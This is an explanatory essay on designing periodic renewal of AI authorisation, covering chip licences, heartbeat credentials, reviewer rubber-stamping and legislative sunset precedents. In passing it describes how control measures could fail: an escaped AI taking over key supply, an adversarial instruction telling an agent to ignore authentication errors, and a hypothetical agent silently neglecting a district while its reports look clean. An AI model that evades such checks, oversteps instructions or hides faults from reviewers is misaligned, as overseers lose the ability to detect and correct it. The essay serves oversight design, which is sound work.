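# Designing periodic AI reauthorization so that it does not become rubber-stamping

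## What it means for an AI system to run only while its authorisation is renewed

Under periodic reauthorisation, an AI system may run only for a fixed period, at the end of which authorised people must decide whether it may run for another. A decision to let it continue is called a renewal. If no renewal comes in time, the authorisation lapses, so the system loses its authority and stops. Ordinary software, by contrast, can run indefinitely once somebody has installed it and given it access, unless somebody switches it off.

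Proposals of this kind aim to make neglect safe by stopping the system if the board forgets, quarrels or cannot decide whether to renew. But if the board approves every renewal, the system keeps running just as it would have without a deadline, so the protection depends on how carefully the board decides.

In this hypothetical example, a regional water utility uses an AI agent (a program built around a language model that acts through other software) to manage maintenance. The agent reads sensor data from pumps and mains, ranks the jobs, books crews and sends them out. The utility authorises it for about three months at a time. Before each period ends, a few named people review the agent's performance and decide whether to renew. If they don't sign by the expiry date, the agent loses its access to the dispatch system and the crews have to get their orders some other way.

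### The dead man's switch and its AI versions

The idea is older than computers. A dead man's switch stops a machine unless a person keeps operating the switch. On a train, it is typically a handle or pedal that the driver holds down. If the driver faints and lets go, the brakes come on without anyone having to notice the emergency. But the switch detects only pressure, so a heavy bag can hold the pedal down whether or not the driver is alert. Railways added devices that require the driver to press a button every so often, but a driver can learn to do that without looking at the track.

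In *Crypto-fed Computation*, Aguirre (2022) applied the idea to the specialised chips that run AI systems. The chips' cores would need a steady stream of cryptographic keys, without which they would slow to a small fraction of their normal speed or stop. Whoever supplied the keys could see how much computation was happening where, and could end a large project by withholding them. Because the chips would idle by default, an AI system that had escaped ordinary control could not continue without also taking over the source of the keys.

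The post sketches several designs. In the one closest to the hardware, the manufacturer stores in each chip a text string and a list of hashes (scrambled outputs that are easy to check and practically impossible to reverse), each of which permits a set number of operations. To release some computation, the controller sends the number that, combined with the string, produces a hash on the list. The chip then erases that entry so that no key works twice, and once the list is empty, the chip can never be unlocked again. In another version, the chip has to spend digital tokens from a wallet that an outside party fills. Aguirre disclaimed expertise in such designs and acknowledged that a chip could request more keys than it needs and save them, and that people who dislike the lock can buy chips without one.

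*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) lists several open research problems, including how to supply the tokens that a system needs to keep running, an idea it credits to Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to a project that it had approved as safe, and the project would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expire soon after issue, there is no point in stockpiling them, and the issuer can shut down every system that depends on them by stopping the supply. The list also includes "mortal AI", code with a built-in expiry date that would run only on hardware that has its own clock and enforces the date.

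Expiring code stops working on a set date, so someone has to issue new code for the system to continue. With a supply of tokens, the system stops only if the issuer stops sending them. The design allows the issuer to automate this supply, in which case the system is back to running by default until a person intervenes.

Chip licences have the most detailed engineering of the hardware proposals. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that existing chips might receive through a software update. The licence is a small file carrying a regulator's cryptographic signature. It names one chip, has a serial number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles; the example licence allows 10^15, which at one to two billion cycles a second comes to roughly six to twelve days of continuous running. When the chip starts up,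 or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence that

- names this chip,
- has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has already used,
- states a sensible allowance, and
- bears a valid signature.

If the chip finds a licence, it records the serial number, adds the licence's computation allowance to a meter, and counts down as it works. At zero, it halts and checks for another licence. A regulator can therefore stop the chip by issuing no more licences. However, because the allowance is measured in computation rather than days, unused licences don't expire, and an owner could stockpile them in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before granting more licences, the regulator require signed evidence from the chip that the owner has used up the earlier ones.

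The technology for licensing AI chips is immature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes research on it as "nascent". The closest commercial product it mentions is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain chip functions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists chip licences among the tools for a global pause on AI training, but says that some of its mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need changes to hardware.

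The chip will reliably stop without a licence, but the design also leaves the grounds for granting one almost entirely unspecified. That gap matters more here than the engineering does. Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences, but advises against chip makers because they might fear bad publicity from refusing one. In the simplest version, an owner would apply by email, and the regulator could choose to ask about the owner, the purpose and the location. O'Gara and colleagues likewise treat issuing licences as mainly a policy question.

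### Heartbeat credentials

The hypothetical water-utility agent might well run on a cloud company's chips alongside other customers' work, so letting a chip licence lapse could stop that work too. It makes more sense to cut off the agent's access to the dispatch system. A heartbeat can do this by sending an automatic signal every few seconds or minutes, without which credentials or hardware stop working.

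*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) presents a credential scheme for swarms, in which a parent agent starts many sub-agents and gives each a credential derived from its own. The scheme addresses the problem that sub-agents can keep running after the parent stops. If an operator shuts down a faulty coding agent, fifty sub-agents may keep changing the code because their access tokens stay valid for an hour.

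In the protocol the parent signs a short message at regular intervals, stamped with the number of the current interval. A sub-agent must attach a recent one every time it authenticates to a service. The service already holds the parent's public key, so it can check the signature by itself, and it checks the message's age against its own clock. It needs no connection to a central authority. When the parent stops, no new messages appear, the old ones age, and every sub-agent below it loses access, though nobody has sent any of them an order to stop. Deochake proves a limit on how long that takes:

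time an agent can still act ≤ freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error

The freshness window is the greatest age at which a service still accepts a heartbeat. The interval is part of the sum because services count age in whole intervals. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a 30-second window, a service accepts a heartbeat during its own interval and the next three. If the parent stops immediately after signing, its last heartbeat is therefore accepted for another 40 seconds, or 41 if the service's clock runs one second slow. At the recommended 10-second interval, Deochake measured 39.2 seconds, compared with up to 3,600 seconds for one-hour tokens.

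The experiments with real language-model agents used shorter settings and a limit of 20 seconds. After the parent of five workers died, the workers made 48 more tool calls over 11.9 seconds and then none. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens had most of the hour left. In another test, an adversarial instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors and continue. The worker tried, and all ten of its calls failed. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by the standards of late 2026, but the block works without the model's cooperation. Its security depends on keeping the parent's signing key secret, because anyone who steals the key can forge heartbeats until operators replace it at every service.

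The protocol also reduces reliability, because a service cannot distinguish a network fault from a shutdown. If no heartbeats arrive for forty seconds, even a healthy swarm freezes, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. Sending heartbeats by more than one route helps, as do grace periods, though grace periods lengthen the time limit.

### Enforcing a stop and deciding on one

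A heartbeat can only enforce a decision to stop that was made elsewhere. Deochake writes that the protocol "does not detect misalignment", meaning that it cannot detect when an agent has begun to act against its operators' intentions. The protocol depends on monitoring software or a human reviewer to notice this and shut the parent down, so the total exposure is the time to detection plus the 40 seconds.

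Detecting a problem can take far longer than all the other delays combined. Suppose the hypothetical water-utility agent starts delaying repairs in one district the day after a renewal, and nobody notices until the next renewal about 90 days later. Replacing one-hour tokens with heartbeats would shorten that exposure by just under an hour, or less than 0.05%.

Automatic monitoring can detect faults sooner, when it works. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that Anthropic had tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. If the monitor misses a fault, no alarm is raised and the heartbeats continue. Human renewal requires somebody to check the system even when there has been no alarm.

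Tokens and certificates can "renew" without anyone reviewing the system, some of them thousands of times a day, though a diagram of the process can look like constant re-approval. A heartbeat signal likewise shows only that a process is still running. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an access token may still be valid after the agent has finished the task that justified it. According to the same paper, simply asking people for approval more often does not solve the problem, because too many requests lead to fatigue and blanket approvals. The choice of renewal period therefore involves a trade-off between outdated authorisation and approval fatigue.

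Software can take over some of the judgement. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should last only while current evidence supports it, and should shrink when the evidence no longer applies, even if the agent has not changed. In the paper's example, developers have tested a trading agent under certain assumptions about the market. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the control system lowers the agent's trading limits or requires a human to approve each order. The method responds to conditions that someone has written down in advance, and Shajari tested it only in trading, with a simulated broker. A similar rule could restrict the water-utility agent when its sensors fail, but people still have to judge whether three months of its dispatch decisions were any good.

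People sign a renewal with an end date, and on that date the service that sends the heartbeats stops sending them unless it has a newer signed renewal. The agent's credentials then expire within a minute or so. This ensures that the agent loses access when its authorisation lapses, but the people who sign must still decide whether it should run for another three months.

### What rubber-stamping means

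Rubber-stamping means renewing authorisation at nearly the same rate whether or not the system is unsafe. A high renewal rate is a poor sign of it, though it is the one people usually look for.

Suppose 100 systems come up for renewal and 5 of them are unsafe. Board A refuses 4 of the unsafe systems and 1 safe one. Board B refuses 5 systems at random.

| | Board A | Board B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
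| Unsafe systems refused | 4 | 0.25 |
| Safe systems refused | 1 | 4.75 |
| Systems renewed | 95 | 95 |
| Unsafe systems among those renewed | 1 | 4.75 |
| Unsafe share of those renewed | about 1% | 5% |

Both boards renew 95% of systems, and neither that figure nor the bare list of refusals is enough to tell them apart. But Board A has removed most of the danger, while Board B has left the unsafe share unchanged. In about three draws out of four, Board B catches no unsafe systems.

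The quantity that separates them is the catch rate, written q: the share of systems that should be refused which the review does refuse. For Board A it is 80%, for Board B 5%. The catch rate needs a companion, the rate f at which a board refuses safe systems, because a board that refused everything would have a perfect q. If p is the share of unsafe systems among those that come up for renewal, then

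unsafe share of renewed systems = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When q equals f, the right-hand side reduces to p, the same result as if the board had not met, however many systems it turned down. This is true of Board B, whose q and f are both 5%, and of a board that renews everything, whose q and f are both zero. The value of Board A's work comes from the gap between its q of 80% and its f of about 1%.

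If most systems are safe, careful and careless boards will both renew most of them, so a high renewal rate is still not a good sign. The invented water utility has less evidence than the two boards, because it decides on only one agent, about four times a year. If the agent is safe, a board as careful as A has about a 96% chance of renewing it all four times, and a board that refuses at random, like B, has about an 81% chance. Their records after a year will most likely be identical. Estimating the catch rate requires systems already known to be unsafe, and a board's ordinary record seldom contains any.

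### Whether any frontier model runs this way today

As far as public documents show, no deployed frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) needs a human to periodically renew its authorisation to keep running.

Companies have alarms and ways to stop an AI system on command. At OpenAI, according to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a small stop-by-default rule, but it applies only after an alarm. Agent Kill Switch, a product of the Salesforce company MuleSoft, lets an operator block the credentials of one agent or of a whole company account. The closest thing in the Axios report to an authorisation that lapses is a chip that would not run without a valid operating licence, which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed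 in 2024.

American law does not require renewal either. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary. Some states go further. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also require annual audits of large developers, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Such audits recur on a schedule, as renewals do, but they check whether a developer is following the rules rather than grant a permission that expires.

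Under these bills' powers to halt a model, it also keeps running by default. The FRONTIER Act, as the Foundation for American Innovation describes it, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge in Washington could order a suspension, at the Commerce Department's request, and only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The same article reports that access to two Anthropic models ended on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and returned on 1 July, after the restrictions had ended. Access ended because of a new restriction, not because an earlier permission had expired.

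Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models, under a framework that it had not released by 13 October 2026. Outsiders could not establish which models the framework covers or whether permissions under it expire.

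## Why reviewers stop catching problems

Measuring how often reviewers miss faults usually requires planting some. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this with people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time, and the reviewers missed most of the planted faults. They may have been tired, unused to seeing real faults, too trusting of the machine, or not skilled enough to judge it. The cause matters for renewal because a board that meets four times a year avoids only some of these problems.

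### Anthropic's test of human approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

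The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, a catch rate q of 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, which uses a language model to approve or block each action. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that auto mode approved.

Anthropic does not report f, the rate at which the testers refused safe requests, but its usage data offer a rough proxy. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts, most of which are probably for routine commands. If the testers refused safe commands at about that rate, then late in a session they blocked 5% of dangerous commands and about 3% of safe ones, which is close to pure rubber-stamping.

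The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command wiped a disk. Each approval took seconds and interrupted other work. A reviewer with a full day and a file of evidence might do much better, but the study had no such group. Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It published the figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and claimed that business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and warned against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

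### Fatigue from volume

Fatigue within the session explains very little of the testers' failure to catch dangerous commands. They were already missing about 83% early on, when they had seen few prompts, compared with 86% overall. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% either. Someone who has approved 50 harmless prompts is more tired, but has also learned to expect harmless prompts. The people who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start.

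Researchers disagree about whether making many decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse, an effect called decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* recounts a well-known study of an Israeli parole board, in which prisoners had a better chance of a favourable decision early in the day and again after lunch. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate on days when they issued many. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no sign of the effect in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service. They point out that most of the supporting studies analysed sequences of past decisions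 without registering a plan in advance. In such data, a change over the day may only mean that different cases come up at different hours.

If fatigue does push people towards the easiest option, its effect depends on which option is easiest. The parole board became less favourable to prisoners as the session went on, whereas users of a coding agent become more likely to approve. A tired renewal board would probably sign if signing took less work than refusing.

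Volume can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, some because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a rested, attentive user would have had this difficulty. A renewal board also has too little information if its file lists how many jobs an agent dispatched but not what happened to the customers waiting for them.

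### The rarity of real faults

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for tools in cluttered pictures. Observers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

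To explain it, they separate two quantities that both affect the miss rate. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a target from a non-target. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Both follow from the share of targets that the person reports, which for a renewal board is q, and the share of non-targets that the person wrongly reports, which is f:

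d′ = z(q) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(q) + z(f)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means the person reports fewer real faults and also raises fewer false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift), but they could still recognise a target about as well as before (the change in sensitivity, 0.13, was indistinguishable from zero). The smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, possibly because researchers left weak results unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller than 1.80. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

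The closest of these studies to expert review took place in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 0.3% of the ordinary cases had cancer, and the additions raised the rate to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the later session.

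False alarms moved the opposite way, rising from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the later session, though that difference could be chance. Putting these rates into the formulas gives a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the later session, which is the usual shift. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. The calculation is rough because it pools several readers, but it suggests that the radiologists in the clinic were also somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the later session, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them, though one might expect that to make them less careful.

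Misses can rise much further when the target is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about airport screening in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that other researchers have found the effect with driving hazards and skin lesions. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

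Inattention may explain much of why people miss rare problems. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter and asked them, after a quarter of the trials, whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, knowing how rare the target was did little to improve predictions of accuracy once mind wandering was taken into account. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, because the statistical models that left it out performed only slightly better than those that included it, and two decades of earlier work suggests it does.

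*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed, including making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at, and splitting the picture into two halves. Filming people made them more accurate overall but did not reduce the gap between rare and common targets. Results for using two searchers are mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was a brief period of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. Becker's group had some success scattering known targets among the real cases, the method behind seeded cases, but mainly when the known targets resembled the ones people then had to find. Rewards may also help, as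 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal.

### Over-trust in automated output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

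Errors of commission are easier to test than errors of omission, and they are not always common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked West Point cadets and members of the public to identify aircraft, then showed some of them an AI recommendation. In both groups, people switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation in fewer than 10% of cases. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

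For a renewal board, omission is probably the greater danger. Suppose the hypothetical water-utility agent closes nearly all its jobs on time but has stopped opening jobs for a district with old sensors. Its report to the board will show a high completion rate and no alarms. Someone would have to compare the job list with another source, such as customer complaints, to find the problem, and nothing in the report would prompt them to do so.

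In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation with 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect but passed the checks anyway. Participants readily noticed the failures that the checks revealed. They often missed the defects that passed the checks and remained highly confident, though many had been active throughout. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A board could likewise hold a long meeting and ask plenty of questions without testing the claim that matters.

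Trust also grows with experience. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at first, but added, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Checking less as trust grows is a sensible way to save effort if a system's past work is a good guide to its next task and its failures are easy to see. It works badly for a fault that appears after several good quarters and triggers no alarm.

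Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If renewal takes one signature but refusal takes a written justification and a plan for doing the work by hand, the paperwork favours renewal.

Giving reviewers more time does not necessarily solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants read a defendant's case file, with or without a computer-generated risk score, and made a pretrial decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it, starting from the number and adjusting too little. Judging a whole case file is much closer to a renewal decision than clicking on a permission prompt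 is. A partial remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Members of a renewal board could write down a provisional verdict from the raw records before opening the agent's own summary.

### Loss of the skill to judge

Even an alert and sceptical reviewer has to know what good work looks like. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which people who supervise machines get less practice at the task the machines have taken over, and so become less able to step in when the machines fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites studies in which experienced software developers lost touch with the code they had to review, and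 relied too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

In the hypothetical water utility, the dispatchers at the first renewal have years of experience ranking repair jobs themselves. They may know that a certain type of pump vibrates for weeks before it fails, and notice that the agent keeps putting repairs to that pump at the bottom of the list. After two years and eight renewals, they are out of practice, some have left, and the newer staff have never ranked a job. The board can still read the agent's rankings but has nobody to tell it whether they make sense. A longer gap between renewals does not help, because the loss of expertise depends on how long the agent has been doing the work.

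The evidence for this is weaker than for the low-prevalence effect. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and part of its support comes from developers' own accounts and from early results, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether the same reviewers catch fewer faults after two years of supervising an agent. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas people supervising an agent must authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That makes the task harder, but it does not show that people can't learn it. Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and do not think that any single one is enough. One remedy, having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, is easy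 enough to try without waiting for better evidence. The utility's dispatchers could rank a sample of jobs by hand every month and compare their rankings with the agent's.

### From clicks to a quarterly decision

A board that makes one decision every three months will not tire the way a tester does after 50 prompts. But it will face a high volume of decisions if an organisation puts forty agents before it in one afternoon. The people who prepare the evidence also have a lot to review. Before the water-utility board can decide, somebody has to search thousands of dispatch records for the few that reveal a fault, much as a radiologist or baggage screener searches for rare targets.

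The board will also seldom have reason to refuse a renewal. Suppose that 5% of the agent's renewals deserve refusal, independently of one another, and that each board member serves for three years, or 12 renewals. The chance that a member finishes the term without seeing a renewal that deserves refusal is 0.95^12, or about 54%. If only 1% deserve refusal, the chance is about 89%.

It is less certain that this would make reviewers too lenient than the search experiments suggest, because people in those experiments had hundreds of trials to learn how rare the targets were. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks, people who get no feedback instead become stricter as bad cases become rare, and begin to count milder ones as bad.

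A renewal board gets misleading feedback. If it renews an agent and the next quarter is quiet, the decision looks right, even if the agent had a fault that nobody noticed. If it refuses, the agent stops, and the board never learns what would have happened. Most of what the board sees will therefore seem to support renewal, which resembles the laboratory condition with the larger shift. This is an inference from research on visual search, and no experiment cited here tested it on a board.

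*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, but can catch many of the resulting misses if they can correct their answers. A board can reopen a question before it signs, so it should make fewer errors from haste. But rereading an incomplete report will not reveal what the report leaves out.

### Whether fewer, weightier decisions get more scrutiny

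Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which would support replacing many small approvals with a few large ones. But users may simply have more reason to reject a plan, for example because they want something slightly different.

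If p is the share of requests that deserve rejection, then

share rejected = pq + (1 − p)f

Suppose users are equally careful with both kinds of request, with q at 80% and f at 1%. They would reject 39% of plans if about 48% of plans deserved rejection, and 3% of prompts if about 2.5% of prompts did. Neither figure is absurd, so the gap in rejection rates does not by itself show a difference in care. The tester study suggests that q is low for prompts, but Anthropic reports no matching figure for plans. Measuring q for plans would require a similar experiment with a harmful step hidden in a plan.

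A controlled study gives some reason to doubt that reducing the number of decisions helps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that saw every prompt.

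In the rule-setting group, people approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Most therefore got through by human approval rather than through the rules, and people were no more careful with the prompts that remained. However, Yan compared whole designs, which differed in more than the number of prompts, and each remaining prompt still covered an equally small decision. The result is evidence against the idea that fewer requests are enough to restore attention, but it doesn't show whether people would do better with a larger decision, more evidence and more time.

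In Yan's study, the group that saw every prompt blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's professional testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differed, but faults were also rarer in Anthropic's test. Seven of the 18 requests in Yan's study deserved refusal, while Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session. If rarity explains much of the gap, a quarterly schedule will not close it, because meeting less often does not make faults more common among the cases a board sees.

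## Making expiry the real default

A board that finds a serious fault still has to refuse renewal, and it will hesitate if nobody knows how to manage without the system. Legislatures have long faced this problem because they often grant powers that expire unless renewed. Texas has closed state agencies by letting their authority expire, but some American emergency powers have lasted for decades because a yearly notice renews them.

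### Emergencies renewed by notice

In the early 1970s, US Senator Charles Mathias discovered that a national emergency declared in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, was still in force and being used to support the war in Vietnam. The Senate formed a committee, which found that four outdated emergencies were still in effect. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers in other laws, but the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. One supporter told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

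Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023) hearing that yearly renewal of national emergencies was meant to be the exception and had become the default. Presidents had declared 76 emergencies by then, and 41 were still in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a later total of 48 in force. The oldest of these dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it for another year on the grounds that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that agreements from January 1981 are still being implemented.

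An emergency may last for years even when someone has considered each renewal carefully. Of the 76 declarations, 69 were wholly or mainly for economic sanctions, which governments often intend to last, and Goitein thinks presidents have generally used these powers with restraint. But the president both uses the powers and renews them, and needs only to publish a notice to do so. Even a late notice seems to be enough. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, another Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. The list still shows it as continued, most recently in March 2026.

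Congress mostly ignored its own six-monthly reviews of national emergencies. Goitein calculates that it should have held 90 of them by 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) identifies two, by a Senate committee in 1979 and 1980. It then finds no public record of a meeting about ending an emergency until a House member introduced a resolution in 2005–06. Congress came to treat the reviews as an opportunity to vote rather than a duty, and an emergency continues if Congress misses one.

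Ending an emergency is also much harder than renewing it. Congress could originally end one by a majority vote in each house, without the president's consent. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, it needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, of which one became law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

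Even a firm deadline is useless if the people it binds can suspend it to avoid the decision. Under the Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end an emergency, and a floor vote must follow within three more. Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025) explains that in March 2025, House Republican leaders, who wanted to avoid a vote on the emergencies behind President Trump's tariffs, passed a rule that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day for that purpose. Democrats had waived the same procedures in 2021 to block votes on the COVID-19 emergency. The Republican block lasted, with renewals, until February 2026. The House then voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency used for tariffs on Canada, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* called the vote symbolic because a veto was almost certain.

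Goitein and others want emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, and want Congress to vote again on each yearly renewal. Several bills have proposed this, but none had become law by early 2025.

### Section 702 and its deadlines

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and can search for those messages later. Unlike the emergency powers, Section 702 needs a new act of Congress to continue.

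Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that expiry dates replace "a presumption of continuance" with one of discontinuance. The 2002 authorisation to use force in Iraq had no end date. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate never voted, so it stayed in force. If it had been due to expire that year, the same votes would have ended it, assuming that members would not have voted differently with the law about to lapse. Lauenroth's discussion of the broader 2001 authorisation gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Because that law supported all operations against Al Qaeda, the pressure to renew it would have been overpowering, though Lauenroth expects that Congress would also have updated it.

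Section 702 is a better test because its deadlines were real. Many members of both parties wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages.

| Deadline | What Congress did | What reformers won |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Extended the law to April 2024 | More time to negotiate |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, hours after it expired | Some reforms, but not the warrant rule |
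| 20 April 2026 | Extended it by ten days after a five-year renewal failed | More time to negotiate |
| 30 April 2026 | Postponed the deadline to June | Tighter search rules in a House bill that the Senate did not take up |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse | Nothing yet |

The House bill would have extended Section 702 to April 2029. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill included monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American's information, approval of those searches by FBI lawyers, and criminal penalties for knowing violations. On 5 June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

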